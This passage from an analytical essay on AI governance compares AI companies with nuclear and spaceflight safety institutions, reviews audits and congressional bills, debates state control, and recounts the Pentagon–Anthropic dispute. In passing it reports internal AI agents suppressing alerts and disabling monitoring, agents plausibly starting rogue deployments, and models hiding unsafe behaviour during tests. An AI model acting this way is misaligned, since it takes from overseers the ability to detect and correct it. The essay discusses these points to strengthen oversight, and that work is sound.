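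Authority does little good, though, if nobody notices the problem. The July intrusion lasted for days, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not monitor its experiments adequately. According to Boone, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the Shuttle program, engineers knew about the foam strike by the next day but could not get anyone to act. At OpenAI, the people with the power to act may not have known there was a problem, so a new technical authority would need its own monitoring.

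Dissent is harder to judge from outside. California's law requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and to update directors on the reports every quarter. That is more than *Columbia*'s engineers had, but Rodney Rocha didn't send his email despite posters encouraging staff to speak up. Naval Reactors also records dissent in writing and gives dissenters a hearing with the director. AI companies may do something similar in private. A company with no disagreement about these models would be more worrying than one with some. Still, some people took their doubts to a reporter, which suggests the internal routes did not satisfy all of them, although people leak for many reasons.

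### Inspectors who need an invitation

Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information on how the company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face break-in four months later differed slightly from the event METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but it was similar enough to suggest that outside assessors can give useful warnings even when they cannot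 test everything.

METR openly describes the weaknesses of this arrangement. A company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR did not always mention redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR depends on good relations with companies that can decline to work with it again, whereas INPO relies partly on embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers.

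The usual worry about auditors is that their clients pay them, as oil companies pay the auditors accredited by the Center for Offshore Safety. METR took no money from Anthropic, but it needs access almost as much as a commercial auditor needs fees, so removing the payment removes only part of an auditor's dependence on the company it audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger audits. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and would report their findings with a stated level of assurance. At the lowest of four levels, which the paper treats as the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, they get more non-public information and examine risks across the company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company,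 but nobody yet knows how to do that.

The same proposal includes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that Congress created to oversee the accountants of public companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had examined. Companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Several people behind the proposal work for organizations that would do the auditing, so they stand to gain from it, but these safeguards address weaknesses that had already appeared in the offshore center.

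The proposal still depends on companies agreeing to an audit or being required to have one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements and decide which AI risks insurers may exclude. Government purchasing had limited success in improving computer security in the 1980s, when the Pentagon was one customer among many, as it is for AI. Insurance has a better record as an incentive, but Nuclear Electric Insurance works because it can use INPO's evaluations, and an AI insurer would first need evaluations of similar quality.

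### Rivals instead of neighbors

The utilities police one another because an accident at one plant can ruin them all. AI companies compete for the same customers, who can often move to a rival quickly. In the earlier example, a $10 million repair removed a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the owner $500 million. If five rivals would each gain $40 million in business from the accident, they expect to gain $2 million between them when nobody makes the repair (0.01 × 5 × $40 million). The owner's expected loss is still $5 million. Nobody in the industry has a financial reason to insist on the repair.

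Suppose instead that the government would respond to the accident by halting all advanced training, at a cost of $3 billion to each company. The owner's expected loss rises to $35 million (0.01 × $3.5 billion) and the rivals' combined expected loss is $150 million (0.01 × 5 × $3 billion), so every company wants the repair. Whether AI companies share a fate therefore depends largely on what they expect governments to do. California sued only OpenAI, and suits like that give each company a reason to avoid its own scandal but little reason to worry about anyone else's.

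The body most like an early INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. INPO similarly warns every plant about a problem found at one of them. The agreement could be valuable if members use it to share incidents like the fifty or more that OpenAI allegedly kept private. But the forum does not send teams to inspect its members or grade them, and it has no insurer or regulator to back it up. Inspections, grades and pressure from insurers and regulators made utilities listen to INPO, and even these took more than two years to change anything at Peach Bottom.

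Antitrust law is the objection companies raise most often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver so that rivals could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The companies do face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). In *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

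Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle to an AI equivalent of INPO than to a joint slowdown. It exists to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, but companies are not obviously restricting competition if they send engineers to examine one another's test environments and keep the findings from their sales departments. INPO's members had to promise not to use its reports against one another. AI companies would need a stricter promise, because the way a company trains a model safely can be close to the way it trains a good one. Anthropic made its redactions because the evidence could help rivals. Using independent inspectors instead of staff on loan from competitors would reduce that problem, but engineers would no longer take home what they see at other companies, which is one of INPO's advantages.

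### Bills before Congress

INPO had the backing of a federal regulator, the NRC, and the United States has no equivalent regulator for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

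| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

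The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Navy's and the NRC's practice of stationing people where the work happens. It would also cover internal testing, which approval before release misses. An evaluator on site can see a test, ask who approved it and notice when the answer changes. But the evaluators would need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and the companies would be eager to hire people with that expertise. Rickover brought his field staff back to headquarters for the top posts, which gave them career prospects that did not depend on the contractor. The evaluators would need similar prospects.

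Putting the AI regulator in the Commerce Department could also create the conflict that the Atomic Energy Commission had, because the department's job includes promoting American business. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress took twenty years to separate the two roles. The conflict might be weaker for AI, since the department does not build or sell models.

The speed of AI progress is a further difficulty. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, those 18 months would bring about three years of progress at the earlier pace (1.5 × 2). METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, would make it about two to four and a half years. Congress passed Price-Anderson before there were many reactors to insure, but the first AI inspectors would face models well beyond those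 the SAFE AI Act's drafters had in mind.

Courts can act in the meantime. In the California case, state investigators seem to have learned of a number of incidents that OpenAI had not published, information that no voluntary evaluator had the power to demand. The penalties may cost the company little, because the state seeks $2,500 for each proven violation. The threat lies in the court's orders and in any profits the company has to surrender. Kierans and colleagues point out that negligence law can do more than companies tend to assume. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio aboard, even though other tugs commonly lacked one. By that reasoning, an AI company could not defend a careless test by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

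Kierans and colleagues also suggest copying Price-Anderson by capping liability only for companies that a federal body has certified. This improves on a cap that protects careful and careless owners alike, but the certificate would be so valuable that companies would have strong reasons to satisfy the certifier rather than look for problems it had missed.

### Whether the practices transfer

One argument that little will transfer is that AI's hazards are less well understood. The Berkeley researchers found that the reliable organizations they studied had nearly full knowledge of their technology, which AI researchers lack. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that aviation regulators can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, but AI has no base rates or well-defined failure modes from which to work out such a number.

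Testing alone cannot show that an AI model is safe. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model does something dangerous in fewer than one task in a million, testers would need about three million tasks without a failure (3 ÷ 0.000001), by the same rule used for reactor-years. This calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A reactor cannot detect a test, but Navaie warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behavior during one, in which case a clean record could even be a bad sign.

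Navaie also examined ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. One person coded the papers, and with a sample of only ten, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations. Researchers in the field seem to be open about uncertainty but poor at having others check their work. Nuclear utilities were in roughly the same position when each kept its operating experience to itself.

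Other differences also count against copying. AI technology changes within months, whereas the Navy refined one type of reactor for decades. AI companies are rivals. Their staff mostly come from universities and startups, where few people have seen their own mistakes kill anyone. The worst harms from AI would fall on people outside the companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found the same objections throughout: AI is software that others can copy and hide, private firms lead its development, and people do not agree on its danger as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

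The most serious objection is that badly fitting practices can do harm. A checklist written for a well-understood machine becomes a ritual when nobody knows what belongs on it, and people may feel safer for completing it, as the Shuttle's managers did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) lists such symbolic compliance among the hazards of AI development, along with constant rush and standards that companies can easily game. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar failure in Japan, where researchers found that nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while procedures remained formally correct.

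But Kroll and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people knew about the dangers behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* beforehand and that organizations failed to act on them. If that is the usual pattern, an AI company can benefit from senior safety staff, traceable decisions and tolerance for what they call "curmudgeons", people who habitually find fault, even if it does not completely understand its models. Kroll and colleagues are skeptical of concern about future AI catastrophes, so their view that organization matters does not depend on sharing the companies' fears about superintelligence.

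The example of the Boeing 737 MAX also fits AI well. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the airliner, although it worked differently in the two aircraft. Two crashes followed. An AI company that tests a model under one set of permissions and then runs it under another relies on the same argument.

The history of Naval Reactors supports the reply. Rickover's staff started without codes or design guides. They had clear responsibility, prompt reporting of small faults and engineers who could refuse a contractor before the technology matured, and these practices helped it mature. Examinations, procedures and alarm rules came later, as the staff learned more. AI companies would struggle to copy the later practices, but they could copy most of the earlier ones now, since someone can report a surprising result, or decline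 to sign for it, without knowing its cause.

Hatz reaches a compatible view from the literature. The works on domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear methods, and many drew their lessons from the points where the comparison fails. One idea they take from nuclear regulation is "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that a risk is below a set limit before going ahead. The limit for AI cannot yet be a meaningful number, but developers can still be given the burden of proof. On the night before the *Challenger* launch and again during Starliner's flight, people with safety concerns had to prove the danger, and no new measurement was needed to see that this was backwards.

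Independent review is of limited use when knowledge is poor, as it was after the foam strike of October 2002. An outside evaluator of AI needs the right to order new tests as well as read the company's, and the money and computing power to run them. Results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July came out in November 2026, when the company was already selling a newer one.

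## Whether state control would make AI development safer

An AI company can write up its own failures and let its staff object, but only a government can send in inspectors or stop a test against the company's wishes. A government could use that power to regulate private companies, or it could take over the work itself. People who favor a takeover have very different reasons and want different kinds of projects.

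### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state control in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI much smarter than people to decide wars, and compares leaving it to start-ups with letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. His main argument is that a private company probably cannot protect its models once stealing them becomes a top priority for Chinese intelligence, because protection would take strict vetting, constant monitoring and guarded data centers. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If Aschenbrenner is right, a company's own caution would do little to make AI safer, because the thief decides how carefully to run the copy.

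He also thinks no chief executive should command such a weapon, whereas courts, elections and military tradition have restrained governments for centuries. He thinks regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes every week. He imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not expect the army to employ the researchers. He admits that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent", but thinks the alternative is worse.

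Aschenbrenner wants a state project so that the United States can win a race, whereas Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership so that the companies stop racing. Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, and Nathan Sanders think commercial pressure has corrupted companies that were founded to develop AI responsibly. Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn the research side of the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. Public bodies would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. Researchers would earn civil-service salaries, and the laboratories would train only as many models as the public benefit justified.

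Hastings-Woodhouse asks what a state project would need to be safe, without taking a position on whether to centralize. She mainly proposes a board of civilian technical experts whose decisions Congress would make binding. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each large model before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use and before the model gained access to new systems. At each point the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set limit. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. A panel would have to resolve technical dissents, and dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them. She thinks nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for much more advanced models yet, so the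 project should expect to pause.

### Keeping several developers

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considered the answer very unclear, but its best guess was that combining Western efforts into one project would probably do more harm than good. Its main worry was the concentration of power. A single project could keep the strongest systems for itself, and no rival would have both the skill to detect wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. Someone inside could more easily build a secret loyalty to a small group into the systems. Forethought doubted that rules against this would bind a project powerful enough to ignore them.

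The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model called open global investment, in which private companies would keep developing AI under their host government's regulation and investors around the world, including other governments, could buy shares in them. Bostrom sees something like a double veto in this, because either the company or its government could stop a project. The model would also spare taxpayers the cost of a giant program.

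Governments can also take control gradually, starting with contracts and reporting rules, then adding resident inspectors, approval of large training runs and seats on company boards. By the last step, regulation differs little from ownership. American politics has moved some way in this direction. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* that an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review. The same week, President Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax that would put half the stock of the largest ones into a public fund with voting rights. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, objected that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already under way.

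Chessen and Martell (*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025) want a large public program modeled on Apollo, which they describe as open, civilian and useful to the whole country, rather than a secret program to build a single system. They would spend federal money on safety research, education, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of national output a year, which would be about $100 billion a year now.

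| Proposal | Role of the state it resembles | Part of the record in its favor | Part that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security project | Customer of defense contractors | The state's control of nuclear weapons | Hanford, and NASA's weak grasp of Starliner |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features | Owner, with an independent technical authority | The NRC's binding decisions | NASA's replacement of its warrant holders within two years |
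| Schneier and Sanders's laboratories | Owner of research, regulator of a utility | Inventions from national laboratories | The weapons plants, under the same owner |
| Chessen and Martell's Apollo | Funder, and owner of some facilities | Wide public benefits and openness | The Apollo 1 fire, in a program with a deadline |
| Several regulated developers, as Forethought prefers | Regulator | The NRC's oversight of many utilities | Davis-Besse, and the fact that AI companies are rivals |
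| Bostrom's open investment | Regulator, and sometimes a shareholder | Private utilities under outside inspection | The offshore regulator that also collected oil revenue |
| Gradual control | Customer, then regulator | Naval inspectors in private shipyards | The Orange Book, when the state was one buyer among many |

Schneier and Sanders point to public institutions' long record of success in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. They do not mention that the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned many of the national laboratories, also owned Hanford. Chessen and Martell describe Apollo's scholarships and spin-offs but not the three men who died on the launch pad. Aschenbrenner does say that incompetent officials delayed the Manhattan Project by at least a year, but he treats this as a problem of getting started, whereas the weapons plants did their worst damage once the program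 was running well.

### One project and the race

Merging the American developers would end the race among them, but not the race with China. Suppose three American companies are spaced two months apart and the best Chinese project is eight months behind the leader. The leader can pause for two months before the next American company catches up. If all three became one project, it could pause for eight months. If the merger frightened China into closing three months of the gap, the project could still pause for five. If Chinese agents copied the weights, the lead would be close to zero with or without a merger.

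A law that made all three companies pause together would also give the leader eight months, without a merger. The argument about domestic racing therefore supports giving the government the power to stop every company at once, and state ownership is only one way to do that. Aschenbrenner doubts that a regulator could act quickly enough. Forethought thinks a regulator could probably control the worst of the racing, but lists this among the points on which it might be wrong. Forethought adds that competition can help safety, since rivals have reason to examine one another's systems and publish their own research.

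A project also has to be willing to use its lead to slow down or stop. Forethought expects that a program justified by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after Allied intelligence found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one. NASA managers had a screensaver counting down to a space station deadline while they put off the foam problem. To prevent this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a founding principle that the project may give up the goal of building advanced AI quickly. She also wants a separate team to develop ways of checking whether other countries are keeping to an agreement to slow down, because neither side would stop for long without such checks.

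Centralizing AI development does not clearly make theft of model weights less likely either. A single project would be better protected than several private ones, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to keep weights from a determined state without government help. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that government help is needed, but not necessarily his view that there should be a single project.

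### Finding people who can judge the work

Aschenbrenner's project would get its expertise by bringing in the companies' own researchers. They could build the models, but the government would still need its own people who could tell when the builders were wrong. Naval Reactors had such people, but NASA had too few for Starliner, which it contracted to Boeing, one of the two firms Aschenbrenner names as a model.

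Schneier and Sanders accept that some highly paid researchers would leave rather than take a civil-service salary. Their plan might still work, because it would begin only after the companies had failed, when researchers would have fewer private offers. A project that began while the companies were thriving would have to pay far more or rely on researchers' sense of duty.

A sense of duty may not be enough to persuade researchers to work for the government if they distrust its purpose. When Anthropic took the Pentagon to court in March 2026, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. The employees' brief doesn't show how many researchers would refuse to work for the government, but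 its signers worked for companies that could have gained from Anthropic's exclusion.

Qualified inspectors could be harder to find than builders. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks neither the Pentagon's inspector general nor GAO is likely to have the technical depth for the job, and that few people know both AI and auditing. She argues that a long list of machine learning publications would not be a good qualification, because a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Her candidates include staff from METR and Redwood Research, the two organizations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

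### Who would inspect a state project

Bringing outside evaluators into a secret state project would remove some of the few outsiders who now check AI companies. METR could publish at least its conclusion about the pace of progress at Anthropic, whereas a member of a secret project's board would need permission to publish even that. California's attorney general would also find it much harder to sue a federal defense program than to sue OpenAI.

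Congress could make up for some of this. GAO's review of the Navy's reactor laboratories shows that classified programs can have outside inspectors. But the nuclear weapons plants had no outside board for four decades, and the one they then got could only make recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board more power, similar to that of the NRC's commissioners.

Presidents appoint the members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 2025 a president who wanted more reactors ordered it to rewrite its rules. An AI board would face a president with far more at stake. Aschenbrenner recalls that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leaders of a new government AI project. That would give Congress a say in who runs the project, but senators would still depend on the director they had approved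 for most of what they knew about it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

All of these arrangements rely on the government wanting its AI to be safe. A 2026 dispute over contract terms gave some evidence of how one government weighed a supplier's warnings.

The terms for the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's model, Claude, had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force. In the fall of 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing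 law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable, but gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a status Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed within a week, under two laws.

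The Pentagon argued that elected officials and the law decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier with its own conditions could fail them during an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had proposed that officers call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned using Claude in an operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that the military cannot plan around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful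 military uses". The general principle, that an unelected chief executive should not have the last word on a weapon, is close to Aschenbrenner's.

The courts disagreed about whether this justified the government's actions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under one law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The evidence also showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic.

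On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and by mid-November the court had not ruled on the request.

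Neither ruling settles whether the state would be a careful developer. Much of the dispute concerned how the military would use a finished model, while the main fear about advanced AI is that its makers will lose control of it. The limit on surveillance was about rights more than reliability. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before approving it for operations, so it was not simply trusting the product. Anthropic had its own interests, including a reputation for caution that helps its sales, and Michael accused it of using the negotiations for publicity.

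The government's reaction is more relevant to safety than its request. It could have ended the contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. Instead it imposed penalties that Anthropic says have cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other suppliers now know that telling the Pentagon a model is not ready for a task can bring such penalties. Morton Thiokol's managers gave in to NASA on launching *Challenger* without facing any such threat. Naval Reactors, by contrast, expects its contractors to object.

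The dispute also weakens Bostrom's double veto. Anthropic did refuse, but the consequences might have put a smaller company out of business. Still, Anthropic could publish its reasons and sue the government. If its researchers had worked on a state project, their objection would probably have stayed in a classified memorandum.

### Evidence that could settle it

Aschenbrenner's case would be much weaker if a private company's security withstood a realistic attack by the government's own intelligence services. It would also be weaker if a regulator stopped several companies within days of finding a danger common to them, since his main objection to regulation is that it is slow. The theft of model weights from a company that had already followed the government's security advice would support his case.

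Forethought would be more favorable to a single project if the government proved unable to protect several companies, if regulation failed to restrain racing among them, or if China did not speed up in response to a merger. It would also want checks that a very powerful project could not ignore, but it had found no convincing plan for them. A very high risk of losing control of AI would also matter, because it could outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent.

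Schneier and Sanders's proposal depends on a condition that could easily go unmet. In June 2026 Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter, though OpenAI was still losing billions. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, which offer an inexpensive way to test the rest of the idea. If those laboratories cannot keep good researchers on public salaries, or if few people use their models, an American version would probably have the same trouble.

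The Anthropic dispute has raised doubt about the government's aims. The Pentagon would remove much of that doubt if its own testers found a model too unreliable for a weapon and the officers who wanted the weapon accepted the delay. It would also help if a second supplier set a limit on how its model could be used and lost only its contract.
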